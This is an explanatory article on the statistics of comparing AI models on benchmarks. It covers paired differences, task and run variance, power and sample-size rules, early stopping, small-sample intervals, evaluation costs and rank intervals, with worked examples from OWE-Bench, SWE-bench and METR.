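Each model's scores vary widely because task 1 is easy and task 4 is hard. Treating the two averages as independent gives their difference a standard error of 20.7 points. But the difference between the models on each task ranges from 7 to 13 points, and the average of these differences has a standard error of 1.5. A different mix of easy and hard tasks would raise or lower both averages together and leave the gap much the same.

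In general, with r for the correlation between the models' scores across tasks, Miller gives

SE(A − B)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 r SE(A) SE(B)

The half-width of an interval is proportional to the standard error, so the same equation works for half-widths. Fable's is 8.4, Astra's is 7.7 and the lead's is 6.7, which gives an r of about 0.66. Tasks that are hard for one model are mostly hard for the other, but the correlation is much weaker than in the invented example.

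Pairing removes the difficulty that all the models share, which doesn't change their relative standing. It leaves the differences specific to one model and one task, such as one model being especially good at designing aircraft, and these can change the models' relative standing. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) makes this distinction with *generalizability theory*, a branch of statistics that splits the variation in test scores by its sources.

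On OWE-Bench, most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. The paired interval implies that the difference between Fable and Astra varies from task to task with a standard deviation of about 17 points. Variation between runs explains less than a tenth of that variance, so unlimited runs would narrow the interval only from ±6.7 points to about ±6.4. For these 26 tasks alone, the lead is far more certain, at 10.4 points give or take 2 or a little more.

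Fable also leads only on average, scoring higher on 16 of the 26 tasks. A fair coin gives at least 16 heads in 26 tosses about 16 percent of the time, so the number of wins alone would not be convincing. The evidence comes from Fable's wins being larger than its losses.

### How much pairing helps elsewhere

Wang compared pairs of models on many benchmarks and found that pairing their results by task usually removes most of the task variation. The companion website, *Measuring all the noises of LLM evals* (2026), gives typical standard errors, in points, for single attempts at two coding benchmarks. Each standard error is based on 150 models.

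| Benchmark | Tasks | One model: total | One model: task part | Difference of two: total | Difference of two: task part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 500 | 2.2 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.22 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 1.6 | 1.3 | 1.5 | 0.25 |

For one model on SWE-bench Verified, removing the uncertainty from tasks leaves about 1.3 points from runs, in line with what Bjarnason and colleagues measured directly. Nearly all the uncertainty in the difference between two models on this benchmark comes from runs. More runs would therefore make such a comparison much more precise, but would not do the same for the comparison of Fable and Astra.

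Two things probably explain the contrast. First, a single pass-or-fail result is very noisy, while OWE-Bench's graded scores are steadier and are averaged over eight runs. Second, some pairs of models are more alike than others. Wang suggests that the same questions tend to be hard for different language models because developers train them on similar data with similar methods. On OWE-Bench, however, the top two models come from different companies and their strengths differ by task. Evaluators can't assume either pattern in advance, so they have to measure the uncertainty from both runs and tasks for the models they compare.

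When run noise dominates, pairing and averaging work best together. Wang illustrates this with HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems, for models that solve about half of them. With one attempt per problem and no pairing, two models have to differ by 11 points before the result is statistically significant. Either pairing or averaging many attempts lowers this to 8 points, and doing both lowers it to between 2 and 4.

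### The dispute over METR's intervals

Readers can easily misjudge overlapping intervals, as a debate about METR's *time horizon* shows. A model's time horizon is the time people need for tasks on which the model succeeds half the time. In April 2026 critics complained that METR's intervals were too wide to be useful. The intervals for GPT-4 (March 2023) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) overlap substantially, although the critics considered Claude 3.5 Sonnet obviously more capable.

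A METR researcher agreed that the intervals are large but said they come mainly from uncertainty about the set of tasks, so differences between models are generally still significant. If the tasks are easier than others of the same length, every model's time horizon comes out too long, but the order of the models hardly changes. The researcher thought the solution was to present the uncertainty better. The reasoning is sound, and an interval for the difference between GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet would show whether it holds for those two models.

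The critics also complained that METR had too few long tasks. METR's researcher agreed, and pairing can't fix this problem. Of the 228 tasks, 82 take people less than four minutes. Claude Opus 4.6 solved 98 percent of those, so they add almost nothing to an estimate of the task length at which its success rate falls to half. Only long tasks could improve that estimate, but they are hard to produce, and collecting even an incomplete set of human times for METR's existing tasks took several researcher-years.

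### Measuring the split

A standard way to express the balance between task variance and run variance is the *intraclass correlation*, or ICC:

ICC = task variance / (task variance + run variance)

An ICC of 1 means a configuration always gets the same score on a given task, and an ICC of 0 means its true mean is the same on every task, so all the variation in its scores is luck. The figures above imply an ICC of about 0.5 for DeepSWE-preview in R2E-Gym, 0.67 for a typical model on SWE-bench Verified and just over 0.8 for Fable 5.2 on OWE-Bench.

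Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues proposed the measure for AI agents in *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025). They ran models with web search 64 times on each question of GAIA, a test of reasoning and tool use. On the hardest level, GPT-4o answered 6.6 percent correctly and had an ICC of 0.30, while GPT-5 answered 44.2 percent correctly and had an ICC of 0.63.

Estimating the ICC accurately requires many runs or a correction. GPT-4o's ICC on the hardest level was 0.43 calculated from two runs per question and fell steadily to 0.30 with 64. Mustahsan and colleagues explain that estimates from few runs exaggerate the differences between questions. The variance of an average over K runs still includes 1/K of the run variance, which is counted as a difference between tasks. Wang subtracts that share, which makes estimates from as few as five runs usable.

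Mustahsan and colleagues also advise trusting a gain in accuracy only if the ICC rises too, but that rule is too strict. Suppose an old model always solves the same tenth of the tasks and a new one solves every task half the time. Accuracy rises from 10 to 50 percent while the ICC falls from 1 to 0, and with enough tasks there would be no doubt that the gain is real. The standard error of the difference is a better test. The ICC is more useful for deciding whether to add tasks or runs.

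A related problem is *overdispersion*, which means that repeated results vary more than a statistical model predicts. Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, start from the Rasch model, which predicts the chance of success from an agent's ability and a task's difficulty:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(difficulty − ability))

If p is one half, eight runs should give about four successes, with a standard deviation of 1.4. In practice an agent may succeed in nearly all eight or hardly any, perhaps because the task suits it unusually well or badly. Buran and Čadek therefore let the true chance of success vary around p, with more variation when a concentration parameter, κ, is smaller. In the usual version of this beta-binomial model, a κ of 3 raises the standard deviation from 1.4 successes to 2.3. Eight runs then provide about as much information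 about the agent's ability as three independent ones would.

The extended model fitted much better on both benchmarks examined, AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) and Toolathlon (tool use). The ranking of the agents barely changed, with a rank correlation of at least 0.995, but the standard methods had substantially understated the uncertainty. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models can rediscover real security flaws, found the same improvement in fit. A leaderboard based on the standard methods can therefore rank models in nearly the same order as the extended model but understate the uncertainty in the gaps between them.

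### More tasks or more runs

If an evaluator can afford a total of B runs, then B = N × K, and the variance formula becomes

variance = task variance / N + run variance / B

The second term is fixed, so the best way to estimate an average over a kind of work is to use as many tasks as possible. Mustahsan and colleagues give an example with 400 runs and a task variance five times the run variance. The standard error is 68 percent lower with 100 tasks and four runs each than with 10 tasks and 40 runs each. It would be lower still with 400 tasks and one run each, but one run per task isn't enough to separate run variance from task variance.

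The calculation assumes that a new task costs no more than a new run, which is unrealistic when experts have to write the tasks. Once the evaluator has used every available task, extra runs are the only way to make the average more precise. New tasks also have to differ in substance from the existing ones. The mathematics test MGSM has 2,500 questions, but they are the same 250 questions in ten languages. Miller calculated a standard error of 0.86 points when treating them all as independent and 1.62 after allowing for the repetition.

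The opposite design uses one task and many runs, as Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka did with 52 runs per pairing on their flight-delay task. This shows the range of results a configuration produces on that task, including rare failures that three or five runs would probably miss. They could also check how well choosing among several attempts works, and whether a program that does well on one year's flights still does well on a later year's. But a single task gives no estimate of the task variance, so even a very narrow interval applies only to that task.

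## How many runs a comparison needs

The number of runs needed depends on the gap between two models relative to their run-to-run standard deviation. If the gap equals the standard deviation, about 16 runs of each model are enough. If the gap is half the standard deviation, each model needs about 64 runs, because halving the gap quadruples the number required.

### The rule for two models on one task

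Suppose an evaluator runs two models n times each on the same task, and both have a run-to-run standard deviation of σ. Each mean has a standard error of σ/√n, so the difference between the two means has a standard error of

SE = σ × √(2/n)

Under a common test, the difference is *statistically significant* if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero in either direction. If the models are equally good, this happens by chance 5 percent of the time.

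The evaluator also wants a good chance of detecting a real gap. This chance is the test's *power*, and the usual target is 80 percent. The measured gap scatters around the true gap in a bell curve, and 80 percent of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard errors below its center. The true gap therefore has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors:

gap = 2.8 × σ × √(2/n)

Solving for n gives the number of runs of each model:

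n = 2 × 2.8² × σ² / gap² ≈ 16 × σ² / gap²

In the constructed example, every generation has a standard deviation of 10 points.

| Comparison | True gap | Runs of each model |
|---|---|---|
| Generations 1 and 2 | 4 points | 100 |
| Generations 2 and 3 | 5 points | 64 |
| Generations 1 and 3 | 9 points | 20 |

Even with this many runs, the test misses a real gap one time in five. For 90 percent power, the factor is 21 instead of 16, so the first comparison would need 131 runs of each model.

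The rule also works for pass-or-fail scores, whose variance is p(1 − p) for a pass rate p. To distinguish a model that passes a task 50 percent of the time from one that passes it 60 percent of the time, an evaluator needs about 390 runs of each.

### What a few runs can detect

Most evaluators can afford only a few runs, so it helps to turn the rule around:

smallest detectable gap = 4 × σ / √n

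This is too optimistic for very small samples because it treats σ as known. A *t-test* corrects for this by requiring a larger difference, which with three runs of each model means more than 2.78 standard errors instead of 1.96. The table gives the smallest gap, in standard deviations, that each method detects with 80 percent power. The last column applies to generations 1 and 2 of the constructed example, whose true gap is 4 points.

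| Runs of each model | Smallest gap, by the rule | Smallest gap, by t-test | Chance that the weaker model comes out ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | – | 39% |
| 3 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 31% |
| 5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 26% |
| 8 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 21% |
| 10 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 19% |
| 20 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 10% |
| 100 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2% |

With three runs each, a t-test has only about a 7 percent chance of finding a significant difference between generations 1 and 2, hardly more than the 5 percent it would have if they were equal. Any significant result would also be misleading, because even if the evaluator knew that the standard deviation was exactly 10, the two averages would have to differ by 16 points to be significant, four times the true gap. Jarmak (2026) warns in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* that significant results from weak tests tend to exaggerate the true difference.

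Picking a model takes fewer runs than proving that it is better. In this example, 34 runs of each generation would put the better one ahead 95 percent of the time, and a wrong choice would score only 4 points lower on average.

### What 584 runs of one task showed

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka tested how well small comparisons work in practice. Their flight-delay task gives an agent a working program and lets it run up to 40 experiments to improve the predictions. They then score the program on a million flights that the agent never saw. They made 584 runs, divided among three studies:

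- The first tried six harnesses with six open-weight models, three times each.
- The second ran three of those harnesses with two models, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek 4.1 Flash, 52 times per configuration.
- The third ran the same three harnesses 52 times each with GLM-5.3, a larger model from the same family as GLM-5.3 Flash.

In the first study, three runs were too few to separate the harnesses. With four of the six models, the best and worst harness averages differed by only 1.0 to 1.3 times the typical gap between a single harness's best and worst runs. Six equally good harnesses would produce a ratio of about 0.9 by chance.

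In the second study, the median run-to-run standard deviation (0.0107) was larger than the whole spread of the six configurations' averages (0.0095). To measure how often small comparisons go wrong, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka took pairs of configurations with the same model and compared the average of every possible set of three runs from one with the average of every such set from the other. The weaker configuration came out ahead in 28 to 44 percent of these comparisons, depending on the pair. The bell-curve calculation used for the constructed example predicts almost the same range, so it seems to work reasonably well for these scores.

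They also used the 16 σ² / gap² rule to estimate how many runs it would take to detect the differences they observed.

| Difference | Size | In standard deviations | Runs per side |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0091 | 0.9 | 21 |
| Best and worst harness, with GLM-5.3 | 0.0067 | 0.6 | 39 |
| Best and worst harness, with GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.0039 | 0.4 | 113 |

The model upgrade was a planned comparison, and there is strong evidence that it raised scores. With the three harnesses combined, the larger model's lead was 7.1 times its standard error. Yet when Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared single runs of the two models, the smaller one won 28 percent of the time. Differences between harnesses are harder to establish. By the same rule, even 52 runs per configuration are enough to reliably detect only gaps of about 0.006 or more.

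The number of runs needed also depends on what the score measures. On flights from the following year, the larger model's lead shrank to 0.44 standard deviations, and detecting it would take about 82 runs of each model.

These numbers come from one machine-learning task and from open-weight models on hosted services, so other tasks and models may need very different numbers of runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka picked the harness gaps after seeing the data. The widest of several measured gaps is usually wide partly by luck, so the true gaps are probably smaller and would take more runs to detect. The counts apply to comparing two configurations, not to ranking all of them. A team that only wants one good program needs far fewer runs, since the best of three attempts was clearly better than a single attempt.

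### Repeating a whole benchmark

Bjarnason and colleagues applied the same formula to average scores on SWE-bench Verified. Their table lists how many times an evaluator has to run each model on all 500 tasks, for the smallest, median and largest standard deviations they observed.

| Gain to detect | SD of 0.7 points | SD of 1.5 points | SD of 1.8 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 8 | 36 | 51 |
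| 2 points | 2 | 9 | 13 |
| 5 points | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| 10 points | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Each repetition involves 500 runs. At the median standard deviation, detecting a 2-point gain takes 9 repetitions, or 4,500 runs, of each model, and detecting a 1-point gain takes 36 repetitions, or 18,000 runs. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 5 percent to 1 percent would raise the required repetitions to 14 and 53, respectively.

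The calculation treats the standard deviation as known, which matters most for the smallest entries. A single repetition can't show how much scores vary between repetitions, so an entry of 1 makes sense only if the evaluator already has a reliable estimate of the standard deviation. For a 5-point gain at the median standard deviation, a t-test would need three repetitions instead of two. The formula also assumes that scores follow a bell curve. Bjarnason and colleagues found that 11 of their 12 sets of ten scores were consistent with one, though ten scores are too few to reveal moderate departures. Scores on a single task can be much further from a bell curve, especially if some runs fail completely.

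The table also covers only these 500 tasks. To find out which model would do better on other tasks, the evaluator has to plan the number of tasks:

number of tasks = 7.8 × s² / gap²

Here, s is the standard deviation, across tasks, of the measured difference between the two models. The factor is 2.8², about half of 16, because s already describes a difference between two models.

On OWE-Bench, s is about 17 points for Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra. The benchmark's 26 tasks are therefore enough to reliably detect a gap of about 9 points, slightly less than Fable's 10.4-point lead. Detecting a 5-point gap would take about 90 tasks. Detecting the 3-point gap between second and fourth place would take about 250, if the difference between those models varies as much from task to task.

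### Estimating the standard deviation from a pilot

To use the rule, an evaluator needs a value for σ, which usually comes from a small *pilot*, a set of trial runs made before the main comparison. But a few runs estimate the standard deviation poorly, and the rule magnifies the error by squaring σ. The table shows the 95 percent range for the true standard deviation if scores are bell-shaped. The last column applies this range to an evaluator who observes a standard deviation of 10 and plans 100 runs of each model to detect a 4-point gap.

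| Pilot runs | True standard deviation, as a multiple of the observed one | Runs of each model actually needed |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 to 6.3 | 27 to 3,950 |
| 5 | 0.6 to 2.9 | 36 to 830 |
| 10 | 0.7 to 1.8 | 47 to 330 |
| 20 | 0.8 to 1.5 | 58 to 210 |
| 52 | 0.8 to 1.2 | 70 to 150 |

Three runs are almost useless for planning. They can show that a task is very noisy, but three similar scores are weak evidence that it isn't.

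Researchers in reinforcement learning face the same problem because training the same program twice can give very different results. Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018), in *How Many Random Seeds?*, show how a small pilot can make the full study too small. A five-run pilot underestimates the standard deviation by about 6 percent on average, but underestimates of 40 percent are not unusual. In one of their examples, an error of that size leads the researcher to plan 7 runs when the comparison needs 17. With 7 runs, the chance of detecting the gap is about 50 percent instead of 80. Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20 pilot runs, followed by a larger sample than the formula suggests.

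Twenty pilot runs of a ten-hour task may exceed the whole budget. If the models' standard deviations are similar, the evaluator can pool them. Five runs of each of three models give about as much information about σ as 13 runs of one model, which narrows the range for σ to between 0.7 and 1.7 times the estimate. The pilot runs can count toward the final comparison with little effect on the error rate, as long as the evaluator uses only the estimate of σ, and not which model is ahead, to choose the number of runs.

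### Choosing the gap in advance

The other number in the rule is the gap. Jarmak advises setting it to the smallest difference that would change the decision, such as the smallest improvement that would justify switching models, and writing it down before the runs begin. That difference depends on cost as well as quality. In the flight-delay study, GLM-5.3 cost about fifteen times as much per run as GLM-5.3 Flash. If a gain of 0.0091 isn't worth that price to a team, it has no reason to pay for a study that can detect it.

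The gap from a first trial is a poor basis for choosing the number of runs. Jarmak built CodeProbe, a tool that turns a repository's past changes into test tasks, and in one test on five tasks, one configuration led another by 0.054. Most of the lead came from a single task, on which it was 0.300 ahead. When Jarmak ran each configuration three times on the same tasks, the lead fell to 0.0035. The difference on that single task disappeared because both configurations scored 0.800 every time, so one unusually low score had created the original lead. Detecting a gap of 0.0035 takes about 240 times as many runs as detecting one of 0.054, so a study planned around the first result would have had far too few runs.

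Calculating a test's power from the gap it found adds nothing to the test result, because a small measured gap always gives low power and a large one high power. Reporting the smallest gap that the study could have detected is more useful. For example, a test with three runs of each model would probably miss any gap smaller than about two standard deviations, so a result that is not significant does not mean the models are equal.

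If the budget can't cover enough runs to detect a difference that matters, Jarmak suggests narrowing the claim or giving no verdict, and preferably deciding this before paying for the runs.

### Stopping when the result looks good

Checking the results partway through and stopping as soon as the difference is significant makes a false alarm more likely than testing once at the end. Suppose an evaluator plans 100 runs of each of two equally good models and applies the usual 5 percent test at five evenly spaced points. The chance that at least one test finds a significant difference is 14 percent, and with ten checks it is 19 percent. Running each model five times, finding no significant difference and then adding five more runs also raises this risk, but by less.

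Early stopping is valid if the test accounts for the repeated checks. *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* (Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues, 2026) recommends *group sequential testing*, a method from clinical trials in which the evaluator fixes the number of checks in advance and applies a stricter threshold at each one. The paper uses Pocock's version, which has the same threshold at every check. With five checks, that threshold is 2.41 standard errors instead of 1.96, which keeps the overall chance of a false alarm at 5 percent.

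In the comparison of generations 1 and 2, this plan would need up to 123 runs of each model instead of 100. But with a true gap of 4 points, it would often stop early, after about 80 runs on average. If the models were equal, it would nearly always continue to the end. Arviv and colleagues therefore also describe rules for stopping when a meaningful difference has become unlikely, or when any difference has been shown to be too small to matter.

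On a leaderboard of 206 models that answer questions about images, stopping once the 95 percent interval had narrowed to ±2.5 points saved 80 percent of the evaluation cost. A comparison on one long coding task probably can't save as much, because it has few runs to begin with. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten evaluations, points out that the savings depend on how difficult the comparison is. Early stopping also takes longer, since the evaluator has to wait for each batch to finish before deciding whether to start the next. Five batches of eight-hour runs take at least 40 hours, while an evaluator with enough machines could finish all the runs of a fixed plan in eight.

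*AdaStop* (2023) applies group sequential testing to reinforcement learning without assuming that scores follow a bell curve. It uses *permutation tests*, which shuffle the labels showing which program earned each score and count how often the shuffled gap is at least as large as the real one. This approach also needs more than a few runs. With three runs per model, the six scores can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways. Even if every run of one model beats every run of the other, a gap that large in either direction would arise by chance one time in ten.

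Other methods let the evaluator check after every repetition without planning the number of checks. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes*, use a measure of evidence that works like a bettor's money. The bettor starts with 1 unit and bets that model A is better than model B. If A isn't better, the bets lose money or break even on average, and the chance that the total ever reaches 20 units is at most 1 in 20. The evaluator can therefore stop as soon as it does. (Comparing many pairs of models requires a higher target.)

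Gao and colleagues tested ten models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Rankings based on one repetition differed from the 20-repetition ranking in 9 of 20 cases, always because of three closely matched models. Their method settled 41 of the 45 pairs of models after two repetitions, but each repetition covered the whole set of problems and so provided far more evidence than one run of one coding task. The method's guarantee also requires independent repetitions, and different random seeds do not ensure independence if the runs share a cache or other state at the provider.

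Bayesian methods combine the data with a *prior*, which describes what the evaluator considered plausible beforehand, to give a *posterior*, the updated probabilities. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) explains that the posterior depends only on the data and the prior, so the reason for stopping doesn't change it. But false alarms can still exceed 5 percent. With a prior that treats all gaps as equally plausible and a known standard deviation, the Bayesian 95 percent interval is the same as the ordinary one, so an evaluator who stops as soon as it excludes zero will raise just as many false alarms as one who repeatedly applies the ordinary test. It is safer to stop when the interval is narrow enough, whichever model is ahead.

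### Intervals for small samples

For graded scores that are roughly bell-shaped, the simplest choice is a 95 percent interval based on the t distribution. Suppose generation 1 averages 62 over five runs and generation 2 averages 66 over five runs, each with an observed standard deviation of 10. The standard error of the difference is 10 × √(2/5), or 6.3 points. With five runs of each model, the standard error is multiplied by 2.31 instead of the 1.96 used for a normal distribution, so the interval for the 4-point gap is 4 ± 14.6, or roughly −11 to 19. With three runs of each model, an interval based on 1.96 would contain the true gap only about 88 percent of the time instead of 95.

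Colas and colleagues recommend *Welch's t-test* for comparing different programs because, unlike the standard t-test, it does not assume that the two models' scores have equal standard deviations. It can still give false positives slightly too often when scores form two clusters, as can happen when some runs succeed and others fail early.

The bootstrap resamples the observed scores and makes no assumption about the shape of their distribution, but it is unreliable when there are few scores. Resampling can't produce scores outside the original range, and it tends to understate the spread, by about 11 percent with five runs. Colas and colleagues drew pairs of small samples from 42 runs of a single program, so any significant difference was a false alarm. With few runs per sample, the bootstrap gave false alarms about 10 percent of the time instead of the intended 5. In another of their examples,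 both the bootstrap and Welch's test showed a significant difference between two sets of five runs of the same program. They advise against using the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs.

Pass-or-fail scores need other methods. If a model passes all three of its runs, the observed standard deviation is zero, so the ordinary formula gives a pass rate of 100 percent with no uncertainty. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated tens of thousands of small evaluations, mostly with pass-or-fail results, and checked how often each type of interval contained the true value. Intervals from the ordinary formula and the bootstrap were too narrow. Even with 100 results, the ordinary 95 percent interval contained the true pass rate only 92.5 percent of the time.

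Two alternatives worked well even for the smallest samples. For three passes out of three, the *Wilson interval* gives 44 to 100 percent, and a Bayesian interval with a prior that treats every pass rate as equally likely gives 40 to 99 percent.

The Bayesian method can also estimate the probability that one model has a higher pass rate than another. If model A passes four of five runs and model B passes two of five, the probability that A's is higher is 88 percent. With so few runs, the prior affects this estimate noticeably. The prior used here has the same effect as adding one pass and one failure to each model's record. Bowyer and colleagues found that Bayesian intervals still usually did at least as well as ordinary ones when the prior did not match the models' real abilities.

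Their simulations have little bearing on graded scores on a single task, for which t intervals remain a reasonable default. A Bayesian model could improve on t intervals by using data from earlier tests to help estimate the standard deviation, the quantity that a few runs estimate worst. But if those tests used easier tasks or different harnesses, the interval could again be too narrow.

### What the runs cost

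The table shows what 20 or 100 runs would cost at list prices. Cole and colleagues' OWE-Bench figures are averages over 26 tasks, so a single task may cost much more or less.

| Model | Task | One run | 20 runs | 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash, in the pi harness | Flight delays | $0.45 | $9 | $45 |
| GLM-5.3, in the pi harness | Flight delays | $8.61 | $172 | $861 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | OWE-Bench | $1.37 | $27 | $137 |
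| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | OWE-Bench | $38.65 | $773 | $3,865 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | OWE-Bench | $52.12 | $1,042 | $5,212 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | OWE-Bench | $105.08 | $2,102 | $10,508 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OWE-Bench | $234.63 | $4,693 | $23,463 |

The OWE-Bench figures exclude hardware costs, although seven of the tasks give the agent a GPU for the whole run. The flight-delay figures exclude reasoning tokens, which made up about a third of the generated text in the second study. They also exclude discounts for repeated input, which can lower the bill considerably.

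Running a small model 100 times on a short task costs less than an hour of an engineer's time, but doing the same with the strongest models costs thousands of dollars per task. If Fable 5.2 and Astra both have a standard deviation of 10 points on an OWE-Bench task, detecting a 10-point gap takes 16 runs of each and costs about $5,400. Repeating this for all 26 tasks would cost about $141,000. With eight runs per task, Cole and colleagues can reliably detect gaps of about 15 points on a single task.

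If one model is much cheaper, the evaluator can save money by running it more often. When the standard deviations are equal, the number of runs for each model should be inversely proportional to the square root of its cost per run. With the pi harness, a run of GLM-5.3 costs 19 times as much as a run of GLM-5.3 Flash, so the cheaper model should get a little over four times as many runs. Thirteen runs of GLM-5.3 and 57 of GLM-5.3 Flash compare them as precisely as 21 runs of each, for about $138 instead of $190.

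## Ranking several models

Leaderboard scores rarely show that each model is better than all those below it, although the ranking implies this. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that four models from different companies scored between 71.4 and 72.3 percent on DeepSWE in early October 2026. With four runs on each of 113 tasks, or 452 runs per model, the highest and lowest of these scores differ by only about four successful runs.

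Readers take such gaps seriously anyway. In his post *Exercises in benchmarking and evals, part 7*, Dan Luu describes people sharing Senior SWE-Bench scores of 25.0 and 24.4 percent, from one run per task, and calls the difference "pretty much meaningless".

### False alarms among many pairs

Ranking M models means comparing M(M − 1)/2 pairs, which is 91 pairs for the 14 models in OWE-Bench. If all 14 were equally good, a test with a 5 percent false-alarm rate would flag four or five pairs as different on average. False alarms tend to come in groups, because a model with a lucky average looks better than several others. Even so, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 80 percent if the models' averages are independent and equally precise.

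*Holm's correction* limits the chance of any false alarm in the whole set to 5 percent. It uses *p-values*. The p-value of a pair is the chance that two equally good models would show a gap at least as large as the measured one. For m pairs, the procedure is:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the smallest with 0.05/m. If it is larger, stop, because no difference is established.
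3. Otherwise, accept that difference and compare the next p-value with 0.05/(m − 1), the one after that with 0.05/(m − 2), and so on.
4. Stop at the first p-value above its threshold. That pair and all the remaining ones stay unresolved.

The simpler Bonferroni correction applies 0.05/m to every pair, which gives the same protection but detects fewer real differences. With 91 pairs, Holm's first threshold is 0.00055, so a gap must be about 3.5 standard errors to be significant, instead of 1.96.

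An evaluator who only wants to know whether one particular model beats each of the 13 others has to correct for 13 comparisons, which makes the first threshold 0.0038. The evaluator has to choose these comparisons before seeing the results, because picking the leader afterwards means correcting for every pair of models.

### Three generations at three sample sizes

The constructed example has three pairs of models, with true gaps of 4, 5 and 9 points and a run-to-run standard deviation of 10 points. Holm's thresholds are 0.017, 0.025 and 0.05. The table shows t-test p-values for an evaluator whose measured gaps happen to equal the true ones.

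| Runs of each model | Standard error of a difference | p, generations 1 and 3 | p, generations 2 and 3 | p, generations 1 and 2 | Ranking the data support |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.06 | 0.28 | 0.38 | No order |
| 30 | 2.6 | 0.001 | 0.06 | 0.13 | 3 above 1; 2 unresolved |
| 100 | 1.4 | below 0.0001 | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 3, then 2, then 1 |

With 10 runs, even the 9-point gap just misses significance before any correction, because it is 2.01 standard errors and a t-test with this many runs requires 2.10. With 30 runs, the evaluator can report only that generation 3 beats generation 1. With 100 runs, all three differences are significant. Real measurements would scatter around the true gaps, however, so an evaluator with 100 runs of each generation would establish the full order only about three times in four.

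These are three separate plans. Checking one growing set of runs three times would raise the risk of a false alarm. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally good models and recalculated the ranking 200 times as results arrived. With methods designed for a single check at the 5 percent level, 30 to 51 percent of the simulations produced at least one false statement about the ranking. Their alternative starts with every possible ordering of the models, including ties, and drops an ordering once there is enough evidence against it. At any point, the evaluator can report whatever all the remaining orderings agree on.

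### Intervals for ranks

With 30 runs, the three models can't be ranked in an ordinary numbered list. Generation 2 is tied with both of the others, but they are not tied with each other. This can happen because a tie here means only that the data can't separate two models.

A *rank interval* handles this by giving each model a range of possible places:

best possible rank = 1 + number of models significantly better

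worst possible rank = number of models − number of models significantly worse

With 30 runs, generation 3 ranks first or second, generation 2 anywhere from first to third, and generation 1 second or third.

Mogstad, Romano and colleagues (2020), in *Inference for Ranks with Applications to Mobility across Neighborhoods and Academic Achievement*, worked out the statistics behind such intervals. In one example, they rank five areas of the United States by a measure of upward mobility between generations. Trenton comes third. Linton is significantly better and Albany significantly worse, while Gordon and Jordan are not significantly different from Trenton, so Trenton's interval is 2 to 4. Jordan's estimate has a standard error five times Trenton's, which can widen the intervals of other areas too. Albany has the lowest estimate by far, but its interval is 4 to 5 because Jordan might be even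 lower. Similarly, a model with only a few runs can widen the intervals of models that have many.

An interval for one model's rank has to account only for the comparisons that involve that model. For all the intervals in a table to be right at once, they have to account for every pair of models. *csranks* (Chetverikov, Mogstad and colleagues, 2024) is software that computes both kinds of interval. It can also list every model that might belong in a top group, such as the top three.

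Resampling the data and counting how often each model lands in each place gives unreliable rank intervals when models are tied. In simulations for *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) found that these bootstrap intervals contained the true ranks of tied models only 66 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for intervals from paired tests with Holm's correction.

The intervals also depend on what counts as a separate observation. In *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) ranked 15 models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, using 57 subjects, 100 questions per subject and 100 wordings of the prompt. When they treated every answer as a separate observation, the models were clearly distinguishable. But when they treated the subjects as a sample from a larger population, the same scores gave overlapping intervals, and three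 models could have been in fourth place. They also suggest separating two models only if the evidence shows a gap larger than a set margin, such as 2 points, because a huge number of observations can otherwise turn a trivial difference into a separate rank.

### Why overlapping intervals are a cautious guide

Some leaderboards assign ranks from the models' own score intervals. On Scale Labs' *SWE-Bench Pro* page, "Rank (UB)" is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own. The top four entries show how it works:

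| Model | Score | Interval | Rank by the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 61.5 | 58.4 to 64.6 | 1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1 | 55.5 to 62.7 | 1 |
| Muse Spark | 55.0 | 51.4 to 58.6 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.9 | 48.3 to 55.5 | 3 |

Muse Spark shares first place with its successor because their intervals overlap by 0.2 points. The intervals would separate only if the gap between the two scores exceeded 6.7 points, the sum of the half-widths. But independent errors partly cancel, so the half-width for the difference is only √(3.1² + 3.6²), or about 4.8 points. The 6.5-point gap would therefore be significant in a single comparison.

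The overlap rule is even more conservative when the models share tasks, because it does not account for pairing. On OWE-Bench, five models would tie for first under this rule, from Claude Fable 5.2 with 54.6 points to Claude Sonnet 5.5 with 39.0. Fable leads second-placed GPT-6 Astra by 10.4 points. The overlap rule requires a lead of roughly 16 points to separate them, but a lead of less than 7 is enough in a paired comparison.

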